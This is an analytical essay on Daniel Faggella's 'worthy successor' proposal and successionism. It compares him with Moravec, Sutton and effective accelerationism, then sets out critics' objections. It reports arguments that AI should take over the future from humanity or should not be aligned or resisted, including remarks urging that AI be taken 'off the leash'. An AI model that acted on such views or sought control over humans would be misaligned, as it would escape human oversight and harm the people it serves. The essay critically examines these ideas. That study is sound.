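# Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor" idea and its critics

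## What Faggella proposes and how it became known

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcaster, uses "worthy successor" to mean a posthuman intelligence so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. "Posthuman" covers any mind that descends from humans or that humans make but that is no longer human, including pure machines and whatever might come of merging people with machines. Faggella holds that the purpose of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, is to bring about such a successor. Most AI companies say their goal is instead to build systems that act in line with human values.

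Faggella founded and runs Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a research and publishing firm. According to Koetsier in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he had interviewed nearly 1,000 AI leaders. Since 2024 he has also hosted The Trajectory, a podcast about, in his words, "what's after man". In May of that year he took the idea to a less friendly audience on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation best known for warning about the risks of advanced AI. About fifteen minutes of the episode, *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), covered what a worthy successor is.

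The Trajectory has a series of at least thirty episodes on that question. In *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*, an episode with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton, Faggella describes the series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The titles he chose for the episodes suggest that his guests give quite different answers. He titled the cosmologist Martin Rees's interview "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". For Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI alignment, the successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI, and the title of Stephen Wolfram's episode leaves open whether a successor exists at all. Other series on the podcast cover AGI governance and US-China relations. Guests do not necessarily share Faggella's view, and they have included Stuart Russell and Toby Ord, two of the best-known academics who warn about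 AI risk.

### What would make a successor worthy

In his writing Faggella has described a being with "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value" than the whole human race. This is a far higher standard than beating the best human at most jobs. The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the first three items, which are all powers. The list does not include obedience to people or kindness towards them.

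This test differs from the one about what people would gladly prefer. An AI could surpass humanity on every item in the list, and most people could still be unwilling to hand anything over to it, because they doubted that it had moral value or did not care how much it had. Faggella uses both wordings, and he seems to expect that someone who understood what such an intelligence was would come to prefer it.

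On Targeting AI, a podcast from the trade publisher TechTarget, Faggella told the hosts, Sutner and Ajao, that humanity would most likely "fade out" not long after AGI arrived. He did not think people would have much control over this, but he said they might still manage "a nice way of bowing out". A reader can accept this forecast without accepting Faggella's ideal, or the ideal without the forecast. Someone might agree, for example, that AGI will probably displace humans and regard that as a plain disaster. Faggella reasons that if humans are going to lose their place anyway, they can still influence only the quality of whatever comes next. He mockingly calls the alternative, in which humans or something close to them stay in charge for good, the "Eternal Hominid Kingdom", and he regards it as a fantasy.

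Faggella calls what ought to grow *potentia*, Latin for power. He means the powers by which living things persist and expand, including shells, eyesight and language. Human abilities are a late and impressive stage in a process that began long before people existed, and Faggella wants that process to continue beyond them. In philosophy, readers of Spinoza distinguish *potentia*, a thing's own capacity to act, from *potestas*, authority over others. Faggella used both words in the title of an essay on AGI governance.

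Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, glosses potentia as "the spark of life", though only as far as he can tell. He takes Faggella to be arguing for a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. The gloss is handy but misses that powers come in degrees, since a spark is either there or not. Faggella's ranking of a successor above humanity makes sense only if one being can have much more potentia than another.

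The image Faggella uses most is a flame. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the reporter Sigal Samuel, describes how he presented it at a symposium in New York in September 2025. He asked his audience to start from the thought that consciousness, meaning the capacity for experience and for moral value, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. In this image, consciousness is the flame and humanity is the torch that carries it at present, but humans may not be the best carrier. If an AI could take the flame much further than people can, and bring about forms of bliss and moral value that no human could dream of, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

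The comparison of humans to a torch and consciousness to its flame already contains much of the argument. A torch matters because of its flame, so once a second torch is lit, there is little reason to mind if the first goes out. Anyone who accepts the comparison has accepted most of the conclusion before AI comes up. The comparison also sets a condition, because a machine that felt nothing would not be carrying the flame, however many galaxies it reached.

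Faggella does not always emphasize the condition that a successor be conscious. On the TechTarget podcast he spoke of "keeping the torch of life alive" and described a posthuman intelligence that could populate galaxies, perhaps escape into other dimensions, and visit parts of space that humans do not yet understand. This description covers potentia but not whether the machine is conscious. Taken together, the two versions require a successor to be able to survive and spread far beyond what humans can do, and to have experiences that are worth something. An unconscious but very capable AI would meet only the first requirement. In *AI After Us*, a recorded conversation, Wright (2026) and Faggella discussed whether it matters if AI is sentient, and later which succession scenarios people should avoid. Faggella specifies a "worthy" successor because he is not recommending that humanity give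 way to whatever AI arrives first.

### Two symposia and a magazine story

Until 2025, Faggella had spread the idea mainly through essays and interviews. In June of that year he held a symposium titled "Worthy Successor" in a $30 million San Francisco mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Wired reported on the event, and other outlets relayed its account. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) puts the attendance at about 100.

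The fullest description of the guests comes from Faggella himself. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, he wrote that they included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". The second claim is surely exaggerated for a party of a hundred. He told Wired that he organised the event because people at the big laboratories know that AGI is likely to end humanity but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it". He presented the evening as a place to say aloud what, in his view, others in the industry already believed. His account of their private opinions is hard to check because, if he is right, they don't voice them.

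A second symposium, by invitation only, took place in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended for Vox on the condition that she name nobody she quoted except the keynote speakers. She reported that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as staff of think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. She did not say how many came from each, or whether any of them represented their employer.

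Two of the speakers she could name were Faggella and Brad Carson, a former member of Congress and Under Secretary of the Army. Carson disagreed with Faggella, saying that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing" and insisting that this option was still open. Faggella told him he was brave to enter "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Carson has also been a guest on The Trajectory, in its series on US–China relations.

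In his own talk, Faggella treated it as silly to want to preserve the human species as it is. He said people could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or they could ask "the cosmic questions". He invited the audience to consider possibilities he called "unpolite, uncouth". He then spoke of the flame and the torch, and the audience applauded loudly.

Afterwards Faggella and a couple of dozen guests went for drinks on the balcony of a nearby hotel, where opinions varied more than the applause had suggested. Some guests were transhumanists, who want to use technology to remake the human species and preserve some version of it, through much longer lives, enhanced minds and eventually minds copied into computers. Others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist proposed that AI should work out how best to merge with humans, after which people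 should "take it off the leash" and let it direct both its own evolution and theirs. He accepted that only a select group of humans would make it through. These views came from guests at the drinks, not from Faggella or anyone on stage, so they are evidence of who found his event congenial rather than of what he thinks.

Vox published Samuel's report on 28 May 2026. Sean Illing, host of the Vox podcast The Gray Area, then interviewed Samuel about the people who regard AI as humanity's rightful successor. By this point the coverage was about a named movement, and Faggella was its most visible organiser.

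### Successionism and its two kinds

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch is credited with the name "successionism". Broadly, it is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity, either as ruler of the future or altogether. Samuel's Vox report uses the term more narrowly, for people who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that it is wrong to suppress AI systems or even to align them with human values, and who would hand over the world to AI even if it meant human extinction. Not everyone on the balcony accepted the label.

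The broad sense combines two claims that should be treated separately. Control successionism is the view that human judgement should no longer steer the future, whether or not humans survive. Its forms range from mild ones, such as giving an incorruptible AI some of the work that governments now do badly, to strong ones, in which people should not decide large questions at all. Experiential successionism, which concerns who has experiences, is the view that a world with AI minds and no humans could be at least as good as the present one.

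An example of the first is the conversation that opens Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*. A man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories told Teslo that once superintelligence exists, he sees no alternative to humans living permanently under the rule of an AI, with luck a benevolent one. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but that this was much better than everyone dying. Humans would survive but lose the power to decide, and the man seems more resigned to this than in favour of it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses a newer word, "handoverism", for the committed version, the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports this. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the essay, so the figure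 is probably best read as an impression.

The conversation on the New York balcony is an example of the second. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if humans did not survive. He reasoned that AI systems have learned from human text, so the human spirit will in some sense live on, and he was okay with it "on the cosmic level". His reason is curious because it relies on what AI systems inherit from humans and leaves out whether they would feel anything. That omission would defeat his argument under Faggella's picture of the flame.

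A person can hold either view without the other. Someone might want a wise AI to govern a world full of contented humans, while someone else might think a civilisation of happy machines would be good but still want people to make every decision about whether to create it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the word also obscures a third, larger group. Torres says many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but want posthumans to replace the biological species, provided that those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

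Faggella's proposal has elements of both kinds. His definition is about control, since the successor determines the future of life, but it allows for humans to go on living under it. His torch speech is about experience and gives no particular reason to preserve humanity, the old torch. He also forecasts that humanity will fade out in any case, which makes the difference between the two kinds smaller in practice. Wright asked him directly whether he is a successionist, and his answer is easiest to understand alongside the views of people who reached similar conclusions before him.

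## How the idea compares with Moravec, Sutton and effective accelerationism

Journalists tend to group Faggella with people who expect machines to inherit the future and think humanity should welcome it. Samuel's report for Vox connects him with Google's co-founder Larry Page and with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement the physicist Guillaume Verdon started in 2022 to push for the fastest possible AI development. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* also links him to Page. The physicist Max Tegmark remembers Page arguing at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have reached similar conclusions, Moravec as early as the 1980s.

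Faggella, Moravec, Sutton and Verdon all expect machines to replace humans as the most capable minds on Earth. They disagree about whether it matters which machines take over, and about what governments and companies should do in the meantime.

### Moravec's mind children

Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and published *Mind Children* in 1988. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* explains that Moravec plotted the growth of computing power, estimated the computing power of the human brain, and extended the curve until it reached that level. He predicted from this that machines would match people intellectually by 2040. He also imagined a later world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He called this world "postbiological" and denied that it meant oblivion.

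Moravec took the word "progeny" fairly seriously. He wrote that the machines of the 1980s still needed parental care, like a newborn, but that within a century they would become as complex as people and then surpass them. He thought they could be humanity's heirs without sharing any of its genes, because culture also passes from one generation to the next, and that movable type and later inventions had made culture evolve much faster. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he loosely compared the flexibility of industrial machinery without computers to that of a single-celled organism, and the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computer power during the 1990s should allow reptile-like competence, and that robots able to learn like mammals would follow over the next half-century.

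By the time of *Robot* (1999), Moravec was describing intelligent machines that would "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". He also expected many of our descendants to become machines themselves to seek immortality. Faggella's list of what makes a successor worthy doesn't include human goals or values, so his successor could be less like us in this respect than Moravec's machines. But Moravec was forecasting what the machines would be like, not setting a condition they must meet before anyone makes way for them, so a reader who doubts the forecast has much less reason to find the word "children" comforting.

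### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, is known for his work in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. He received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025. He was the second guest in Faggella's Worthy Successor series. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Trajectory* lists the episode as "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", dated 9 August 2024.

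The notes to that episode contain little beyond the title and some links, but Sutton made what seems to be the same point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. Patel worried about entities that people don't fully understand gaining so much power so fast. Sutton replied that most of humanity has no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states anyway. This is true of individuals, but the point is weaker for humanity as a whole, because the few who do control atom bombs are human and need food and a habitable planet as much as everyone else does.

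Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will then go beyond the human level to superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that either AI or humans augmented by AI would succeed us.

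The first step implicitly rules out a joint decision to stop. Anyone who thinks the major powers could make and enforce such a decision doesn't have to accept the conclusion. The last step is also open to doubt, since intelligence is only one source of power.

Sutton thinks succession is coming but does not claim that this makes it good. He told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, though he encouraged people to think positively. He called plants, animals and people "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He sees AI as the start of an age in which intelligent beings design other intelligent beings, a change he ranks with the appearance of stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

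Patel objected that kinship doesn't settle much, since the Nazis were human and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that people's attitudes to change depend on how good they think the present is, and that he thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and suggested giving AIs robust values, much as parents give their children values without trying to plan their lives. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values, then allowed that teaching general principles could help, and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That is a standard for how a handover should happen, and it would not help anyone decide which AI ought to receive power.

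He has been blunter elsewhere. In a 2025 essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the writer asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He began his answer by saying he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people should not resist their rise.

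Sutton's politics follow from this. In his abstract for *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA, he opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and favours decentralised cooperation. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he prefers decentralised cooperation even to a common purpose. An international AI regulator seems hard to reconcile with these views.

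### Verdon and the "will of the universe"

Verdon set out the theory behind his movement in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which concerns how matter rearranges itself when energy flows through it. Verdon reads it as showing that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it to entropy. Living things do this, and do more of it as they multiply, so he regards evolution as a special case. He sees intelligence as a faster version of the same process, because it helps organisms find resources. He treats companies and states as larger organisms made of many agents, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to the useful ones. E/acc aims to help this process along, which Verdon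 calls following the "will of the universe".

A commenter on the notes compared this to a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The comparison is unkind, but it shows the gap in the argument. Even if physics makes some future likely, that is no reason to prefer it. It is also unclear why a tendency that the universe favours exponentially would need a movement to support it.

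Verdon argues separately against regulation, citing the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In Verdon's version, the rate at which a population's average fitness changes is proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. A society that tries many different things should therefore adapt faster than one that suppresses variety. He adds that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spoils everything below. These points are reasonable for many industries, but they assume that failures stay local. Selection cannot help a society adapt if one experiment kills everyone.

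According to the notes, effective accelerationism has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", which Verdon contrasts with transhumanism. He thinks consciousness and intelligence will have to move into something other than biological bodies to reach the stars. He sets no standard for what should replace humans and says little about people now alive. The closest he comes to a safeguard is his prediction that conscious minds will outcompete "zombie" intelligences, those without consciousness, so nobody needs to worry about them.

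### What Faggella says about the label and the race

Faggella's own view of the successionist label is hard to establish from written sources. When he spoke with Wright in January 2026, they spent about six minutes on whether he is a successionist, but Wright's published notes do not include his answer. They also compared successionism with accelerationism in a segment for paying subscribers. Another chapter in that segment is called "How AI moguls rationalize their race to AGI", which suggests a critical view of the race, though Wright may have chosen the wording. Whatever Faggella told him, his proposal fits the broad definition of successionism.

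The evidence about the race itself is better. Faggella's essay *The International Governance of AI* is undated, but he treats Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI as the start of a new contest, which places the essay around 2019. It does not prove what he thinks now, but he was still citing it for his AGI Governance interviews in November and December 2024, according to episode notes collected by My Podcast Data, so he had probably not abandoned it.

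The essay's slogan is "We unite or we fight". Faggella assumed that people always act in their own interest and that an arms race is therefore the default for any powerful technology. He expected very powerful AI and brain enhancement to become viable between about 2040 and 2060, and thought a war over them could end in human extinction. He proposed a global governance structure with two jobs, steering and transparency. Steering meant keeping a "map" of possible futures for intelligence, with the support of the world's population, and planning a route towards the better ones. Transparency meant having a global task force detect and deter stockpiling, aggression and "foolhardy development". He said this would have to be far more complex than nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

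Faggella wants governance to guide the transition and prevent a war over it, not to keep humans on top. In the same essay he writes that every species dies off or evolves into something else, and that people may be able to slow the evolution of intelligence but cannot stop it. He admits that he sees "absolutely no clear path forward", and that agreement on which futures to aim for is "probably impossible". These are large concessions, because the steering half of his plan depends on such agreement. They also bring him close to the first step of Sutton's argument, that humanity has no common view. Sutton takes this as a fixed fact and even prefers it to a common purpose, while Faggella sees it as the main danger.

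His later statements are similar but vaguer. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* sums up his position on regulation as "the right amount of it", and he has written of a "Goldilocks zone" for AGI governance. By 2026 his governance series had reached its twelfth episode, *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination*, with the technology critic Aza Raskin. He has aired both Jaan Tallinn's case for a pause and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that regulation may do more harm than good, so his guest list doesn't reveal his own position. The governance essay contains no call for a pause, and it remains unclear how much delay he would accept today.

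| | Moravec | Sutton | Verdon (e/acc) | Faggella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is succession inevitable? | He forecasts it from growth in computing | Yes, by AI or augmented humans | Physics strongly favours it | Yes in the long run, but people can guide it |
| Would any capable AI do? | He expects heirs that share human values | He sets no test for the AI | Competition decides | No, it must be worthy |
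| Must it be conscious? | Not among the traits he lists | Not part of his argument | He predicts that it will be | Yes in his flame image, less clearly elsewhere |
| Fast or slow? | He sets no pace | No restraint based on fear | As fast as possible | Racing is dangerous and slowing may be possible |
| What happens to living humans? | Machines usurp them, though some may join in | Change should be voluntary, with no promise of survival | He says little | They probably fade out, with luck gracefully |
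| What policy follows? | He offers a forecast more than a programme | Decentralised cooperation | Free markets and light regulation | Global governance and transparency |

### A race that ends in a machine without experience

A single case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose several laboratories race, and the winner builds an AI that can outthink all of humanity and spread through the galaxy but feels nothing.

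Verdon would presumably respond first that this won't last, because conscious rivals will overtake the machine. He asserts this in his notes without evidence, and the example supposes that the machine has already won. If it goes on winning, his theory gives him no grounds to object, because it ranks civilisations by how much energy they find and use. The notes refer at one point to "the light of consciousness/intelligence", as though the two were the same thing. But the machine in this example is intelligent without being conscious, and the thermodynamic argument is only a reason to favour intelligence.

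Sutton's argument would also be the same if the winner of the race felt nothing. He often says that experience is the foundation of intelligence, but he means that a system learns from its own interactions with the world, which a machine could do without feeling anything. The winner would still be a designed intelligence that gains resources and power. Sutton might well object if its makers imposed it on everyone else. His comparison with slavery would be harder to apply, since it is unclear how anyone could wrong a machine that has no inner life.

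For Moravec, much would depend on what the machine had inherited. A machine that had learned human skills and shared human goals would meet his description of a child of our minds, because he does not list feeling among its traits. Whether machines have experiences would matter more to the people he expected to become machines themselves, because someone who wants to live forever as a machine has good reason to ask what, if anything, they would experience.

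Faggella has the clearest grounds for rejecting this AI. In his image of the flame and the torch, it carries no flame, and it came out of the kind of contest that he wanted a global authority to prevent. In the governance essay he had already traced humanity's moral value to its "rich consciousness" as well as to its ability to understand and create. But potentia would count in the AI's favour. He acknowledged among the difficulties for his plan that ungoverned competition might produce a far more capable AI, better able to survive and "populate the galaxy", and that nobody can tell which paths lead to more suffering. If the ability to survive and expand were enough, this would be an argument for leaving the competition ungoverned. Faggella therefore has to require consciousness to keep his position distinct from Verdon's.

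Faggella, Moravec, Sutton and the effective accelerationists can fairly be grouped together on the subject of human supremacy. None of them thinks that humans have a permanent right to direct the future, and all see humanity as only one stage in a much longer evolutionary story. A critic who rejects that view has good reason to reject all four.

The grouping is misleading on policy. Samuel warns in Vox that successionists are building political power alongside technology investors who want to escape democratic governments, some of them through company-run "network states". This fits Verdon, who writes warmly in his notes about network states and competition between them. Faggella, by contrast, argues in his essay that more democracies would mean more peace, and he calls for a worldwide body with the power to detect and deter reckless AI development. Verdon describes that kind of top-down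 control in his notes as "doomed to failure".

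## Objections to the argument for a successor

Faggella's case for a successor comes down to four claims, the last of which he draws from the other three:

1. What matters is conscious life and its growth, and the human species matters only as one carrier of it.
2. Humanity will not last in its present form.
3. An AI could carry what matters much further than humans can.
4. People should therefore aim to build such an AI, and should prefer that it lead.

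Each of these has some basis in Faggella's words. He expressed the first through the metaphor of the flame and the torch, and more rudely in a tweet that the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*: "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". The second underlies his governance essay, in which he treats no species as permanent. In his notes to *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he treats it as settled that AGI and the merging of people with machines "are going to radically expand the process of life beyond humanity".

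Faggella is sometimes more careful about the third claim. In New York he only asked what people should do *if* an AI could take the flame much further, though in another tweet he wrote of "the kind that is above man as man is above rodents". He assumes the fourth claim in his interview series about minds that "deserve to steer" the future. But a mind can be valuable without deserving to steer. Most people think a child's life is worth at least as much as an adult's, without concluding that children should govern.

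### Valuable to whom?

Writing in Vox, Samuel objects to the scale on which Faggella compares humans with their successors. She argues that people who accept being replaced by a more valuable species have to say to whom it is more valuable. She thinks value is always value to someone, never assigned from a cosmic point of view, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

Samuel's point casts doubt on the neutral ranking that would put an AI above us, but it doesn't show that an AI's life would lack value. A conscious AI would be someone too, and its life could matter to it as much as ours matter to us.

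Faggella can reply that people already rank lives. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel starts from the common judgement that a human life deserves priority over a frog's, and asks whether some future being might deserve the same priority over a human. The most straightforward way for a being to qualify would be to have much more of whatever already counts. If that is the capacity for pleasure, a machine with a vastly greater capacity might rank higher. But many people think moral standing has a maximum that every human already has, and on that view an AI could equal us but never outrank us. Faggella's comparison with rodents only works if moral standing can exceed the human level.

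Faggella could argue instead that a civilisation of a trillion digital minds might contain more value than ours even if no single mind outranked a person. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who appeared on The Trajectory in September 2024, gives a reason to doubt this in *My podcast with Dan Faggella*. He rejects "meat chauvinism" but suspects that whatever is special about human minds has to do with the fact that nobody can copy, predict or rewind them. If so, a program that someone can restore from a backup might not matter in the same way.

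In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy challenged Aaronson's doubt about the value of digital minds. She imagined a scientist who secretly replaces the quantum state in a baby's brain with one he has prepared and recorded, so that he could in principle duplicate her. The baby grows up, marries and has children. Kosoy asked whether the woman's husband should stop loving her if he found out. Aaronson replied that if a warehouse held a thousand identical copies of someone he loved, and the owner shot a few and printed replacements, he thought he would learn to live with it. Another reader asked why a backup would excuse a shooting when wiping a victim's memory wouldn't excuse a rape. That seems a good reply, and copies would in any case diverge as they had different experiences. Aaronson's doubt is strongest for identical copies, so it is a reason to be careful about how we count minds, but it doesn't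 show that digital minds are worthless.

### The forest and the word "potentia"

One critic of successionism tells a parable in which a stranger offers a walker a better forest, made of plastic plants and drones, with more greenness and more birdsong. The walker prefers real plants and, when asked why, lists growth, variety, smell, insects and the rustle of leaves. The stranger replies that advanced technology could supply more of everything on the list, so only a backward person would cling to the original. The critic argues that nobody can list what is good about a forest, or about love or happiness, so completely that it would be safe to maximise the list and throw away the original.

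A reader of the parable objected that plastic is a lazy idea of a better forest. One could instead imagine redwood-sized trees with walkways between them, glowing mushrooms that light the paths at night, and bears that never attack anyone. This reader would be elated if such a forest existed somewhere, but would not want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety also has value. Applied to minds, this objection supports creating posthumans alongside people but gives little support to replacing people with them.

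The same critic argues that most single-word accounts of value become absurd at the extreme. Complexity, if it means the length of the shortest program that could reproduce a thing, is greatest for random noise. Entropy is greatest in a dispersed cloud of gas, and its opposite, negentropy, is greatest in a universe frozen at absolute zero. "Intelligence" seems to escape this problem only because nobody has defined it well enough to find its absurd maximum. The critic accuses Faggella of dodging the problem by inventing a word, potentia, that is too vague to test. Faggella did not invent the word, which is much older, but the complaint about its vagueness still stands.

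A defender of Faggella replied that potentia is not such a quantity. The defender offered a personal reading, in which potentia means life growing more complex in ways that respect individual people, and the Worthy Successor interviews are about what kind of process should shape the future, without presupposing that AIs will replace us. This reading is attractive but gentler than what Faggella has written. His list of what makes a successor worthy doesn't include respect for individual humans, and his ranking of a successor above humanity depends on potentia being a quantity.

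The argument from extremes is strong against anyone who wants to maximise potentia, but Faggella does not have to say that potentia should be as large as possible. He could use it only to compare, just as a doctor can judge one patient healthier than another without knowing what infinite health would be. The argument is much weaker against that use.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

Nina Panickssery accepts much of Faggella's first claim. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. But she opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not let her relatives be killed or sterilised to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she sees no reason to accept the same for humanity.

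She does accept very gradual improvement, like the evolution from apes to humans, so long as each generation comes from the last and has its approval. She contrasts this with a world in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The chimps would have reason to object even if the llamas were better by any neutral standard. She would even accept human families evolving at great speed inside a computer simulation, but every generation would have to really live, because she values her children for themselves and not as a means to grandchildren.

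One reply is that people need not endorse a preference merely because biology gave it to them. Many people have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and they work hard to suppress it. Panickssery's defenders can say that this urge wrecks other things people want, while love of one's own kind mostly doesn't. But if sentient AIs are possible and humans leave no room for them, a preference for humans may also prevent a great deal of happiness.

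Others might also be able to use Panickssery's argument. If people may favour their own kind without justifying it to anyone, then AIs might do the same, and so might engineers who feel closer to their machines than to humans ten thousand years from now. This would probably not trouble Panickssery, who doesn't expect strangers to love her family as she does and thinks most people share her wish for the species to continue. She wants only to give humans a reason to refuse to step aside, and her argument does that, but it would not persuade someone like Faggella, who doesn't share her preference.

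She and Faggella might agree if they made the same forecast. He expects humanity to fade out, while she thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low. But she says that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.

### What follows if humanity won't last

Few of these critics believe that humans will stay as they are. Samuel accepts that people will look different in a thousand or a million years. But humanity "not lasting in its present form" could mean extinction, merging with machines, or descendants who live for centuries and still think of themselves as human. The lead has to pass to an AI in only some of these futures.

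Shapiro used to hold the view he now rejects, and he still accepts much of it in his essay of 14 November 2026. He borrows a scheme from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which most organisms are largely fixed by their genes, humans can also learn, and machines could redesign themselves completely. He sees no law of physics that makes the human form the peak of intelligence. He expects machines to overtake people on every ability that matters, because people always want the next improvement, but he denies that replacement follows.

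One of Shapiro's reasons is commercial. Humans put themselves first, so there is no money in replacing them, and in his words "No AI God will get investors". This seems too quick, because investors could pay for a successor without wanting one if they simply want each year's system to be more useful than the last. Shapiro raises this possibility, imagining people who hand over one decision after another until machines run everything, but says only that he isn't convinced. His better reason is that people with access to superintelligence might use it to perfect the human body rather than leave it behind, and he sees no reason to think this less likely. Faggella mocks that future as the "Eternal Hominid Kingdom", but the phrase doesn't show that it is impossible.

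Shapiro's remaining objection is to the moral duty, of which he asks "says who?" He thinks Faggella must believe that humanity is inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and that even if machines were superior, it would be a "non sequitur from hell" to conclude that they must take over the cosmos. Shapiro is right on the second point, because being valuable is different from deserving to lead. But Faggella's argument doesn't require a low view of humanity, since someone can think humanity is good and still prefer a better successor. Faggella has tweeted about "dumb apes," though, so it is understandable if readers hear contempt for humanity.

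### From some successor to the likely one

Kulveit usefully distinguishes the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day, and may even be desirable, from the much bolder claim that the successions likely to occur if nobody prevents them are good. He accuses successionists of defending the first and then behaving as if they had established the second. Faggella is less open to this criticism than most, because he insists on the word "worthy" and has called for a global authority to prevent a reckless race. He is more open to it when he talks of a nice way of bowing out, which a reader could take as advice to accept whatever successor arrives.

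Kulveit also objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. In principle, Faggella's definition meets this objection, since a worthy successor is one that people would *gladly* prefer. But "would" can refer to what people actually choose, in which case a stubborn majority could block the handover permanently. It can also refer to what they would choose if they understood more, but then somebody has to decide what that is, and the people overruled have not consented. Kulveit adds that the living have no right to choose the end of the species for everyone who might yet be born, against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to get us here.

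Kulveit's other two points are about timing. Nobody understands consciousness or value well enough to know what might vanish along with humanity, and the loss could be permanent. Humans could also become much wiser, individually and especially collectively. A much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to a successor, and Kulveit thinks that would be very different from losing out to competition now. Faggella has some reason to agree. If the goal is the growth of life across galaxies over billions of years, a few centuries of preparation would be a very short delay. To reject waiting, he would need to argue that it is dangerous, perhaps because humans are likely to destroy themselves first, or that it is impossible because someone will build AGI regardless. The argument for haste would then rest on those predictions rather than on the value of the successor.

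Several of Faggella's guests favour something other than a handover, judging by the titles he gave their episodes. In May 2024 he released *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*, with Dileep George, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The idea in the title breaks the last step of the argument, because even an AI that could help conscious life spread through the galaxy might do so as a tool, with people deciding where it went. Faggella would probably answer that a mind as far above us as we are above rodents would not remain a tool for long. That answer addresses what people can control, but not what they should want.

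Two months later, Faggella opened the Worthy Successor series with an episode with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, titled *AGI That Saves Room for Us*. A successor that left room for humans could still satisfy Faggella's definition. Yudkowsky's episode is about augmenting humans as a safer path. This fits Kulveit's hope for wiser humans and needn't conflict with Faggella's goal, because a sufficiently augmented human would count as posthuman. Faggella's interviews with Connor Leahy and Andrea Miotti, released two weeks apart around the start of 2025, are titled "Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race" and "A Human-First AI Future". Faggella's own governance essay shows that a person can want to stop a race and still hope for a worthy successor, but the second title is harder to reconcile with his view because he thinks people should get over putting humans first.

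### Recognising a worthy successor

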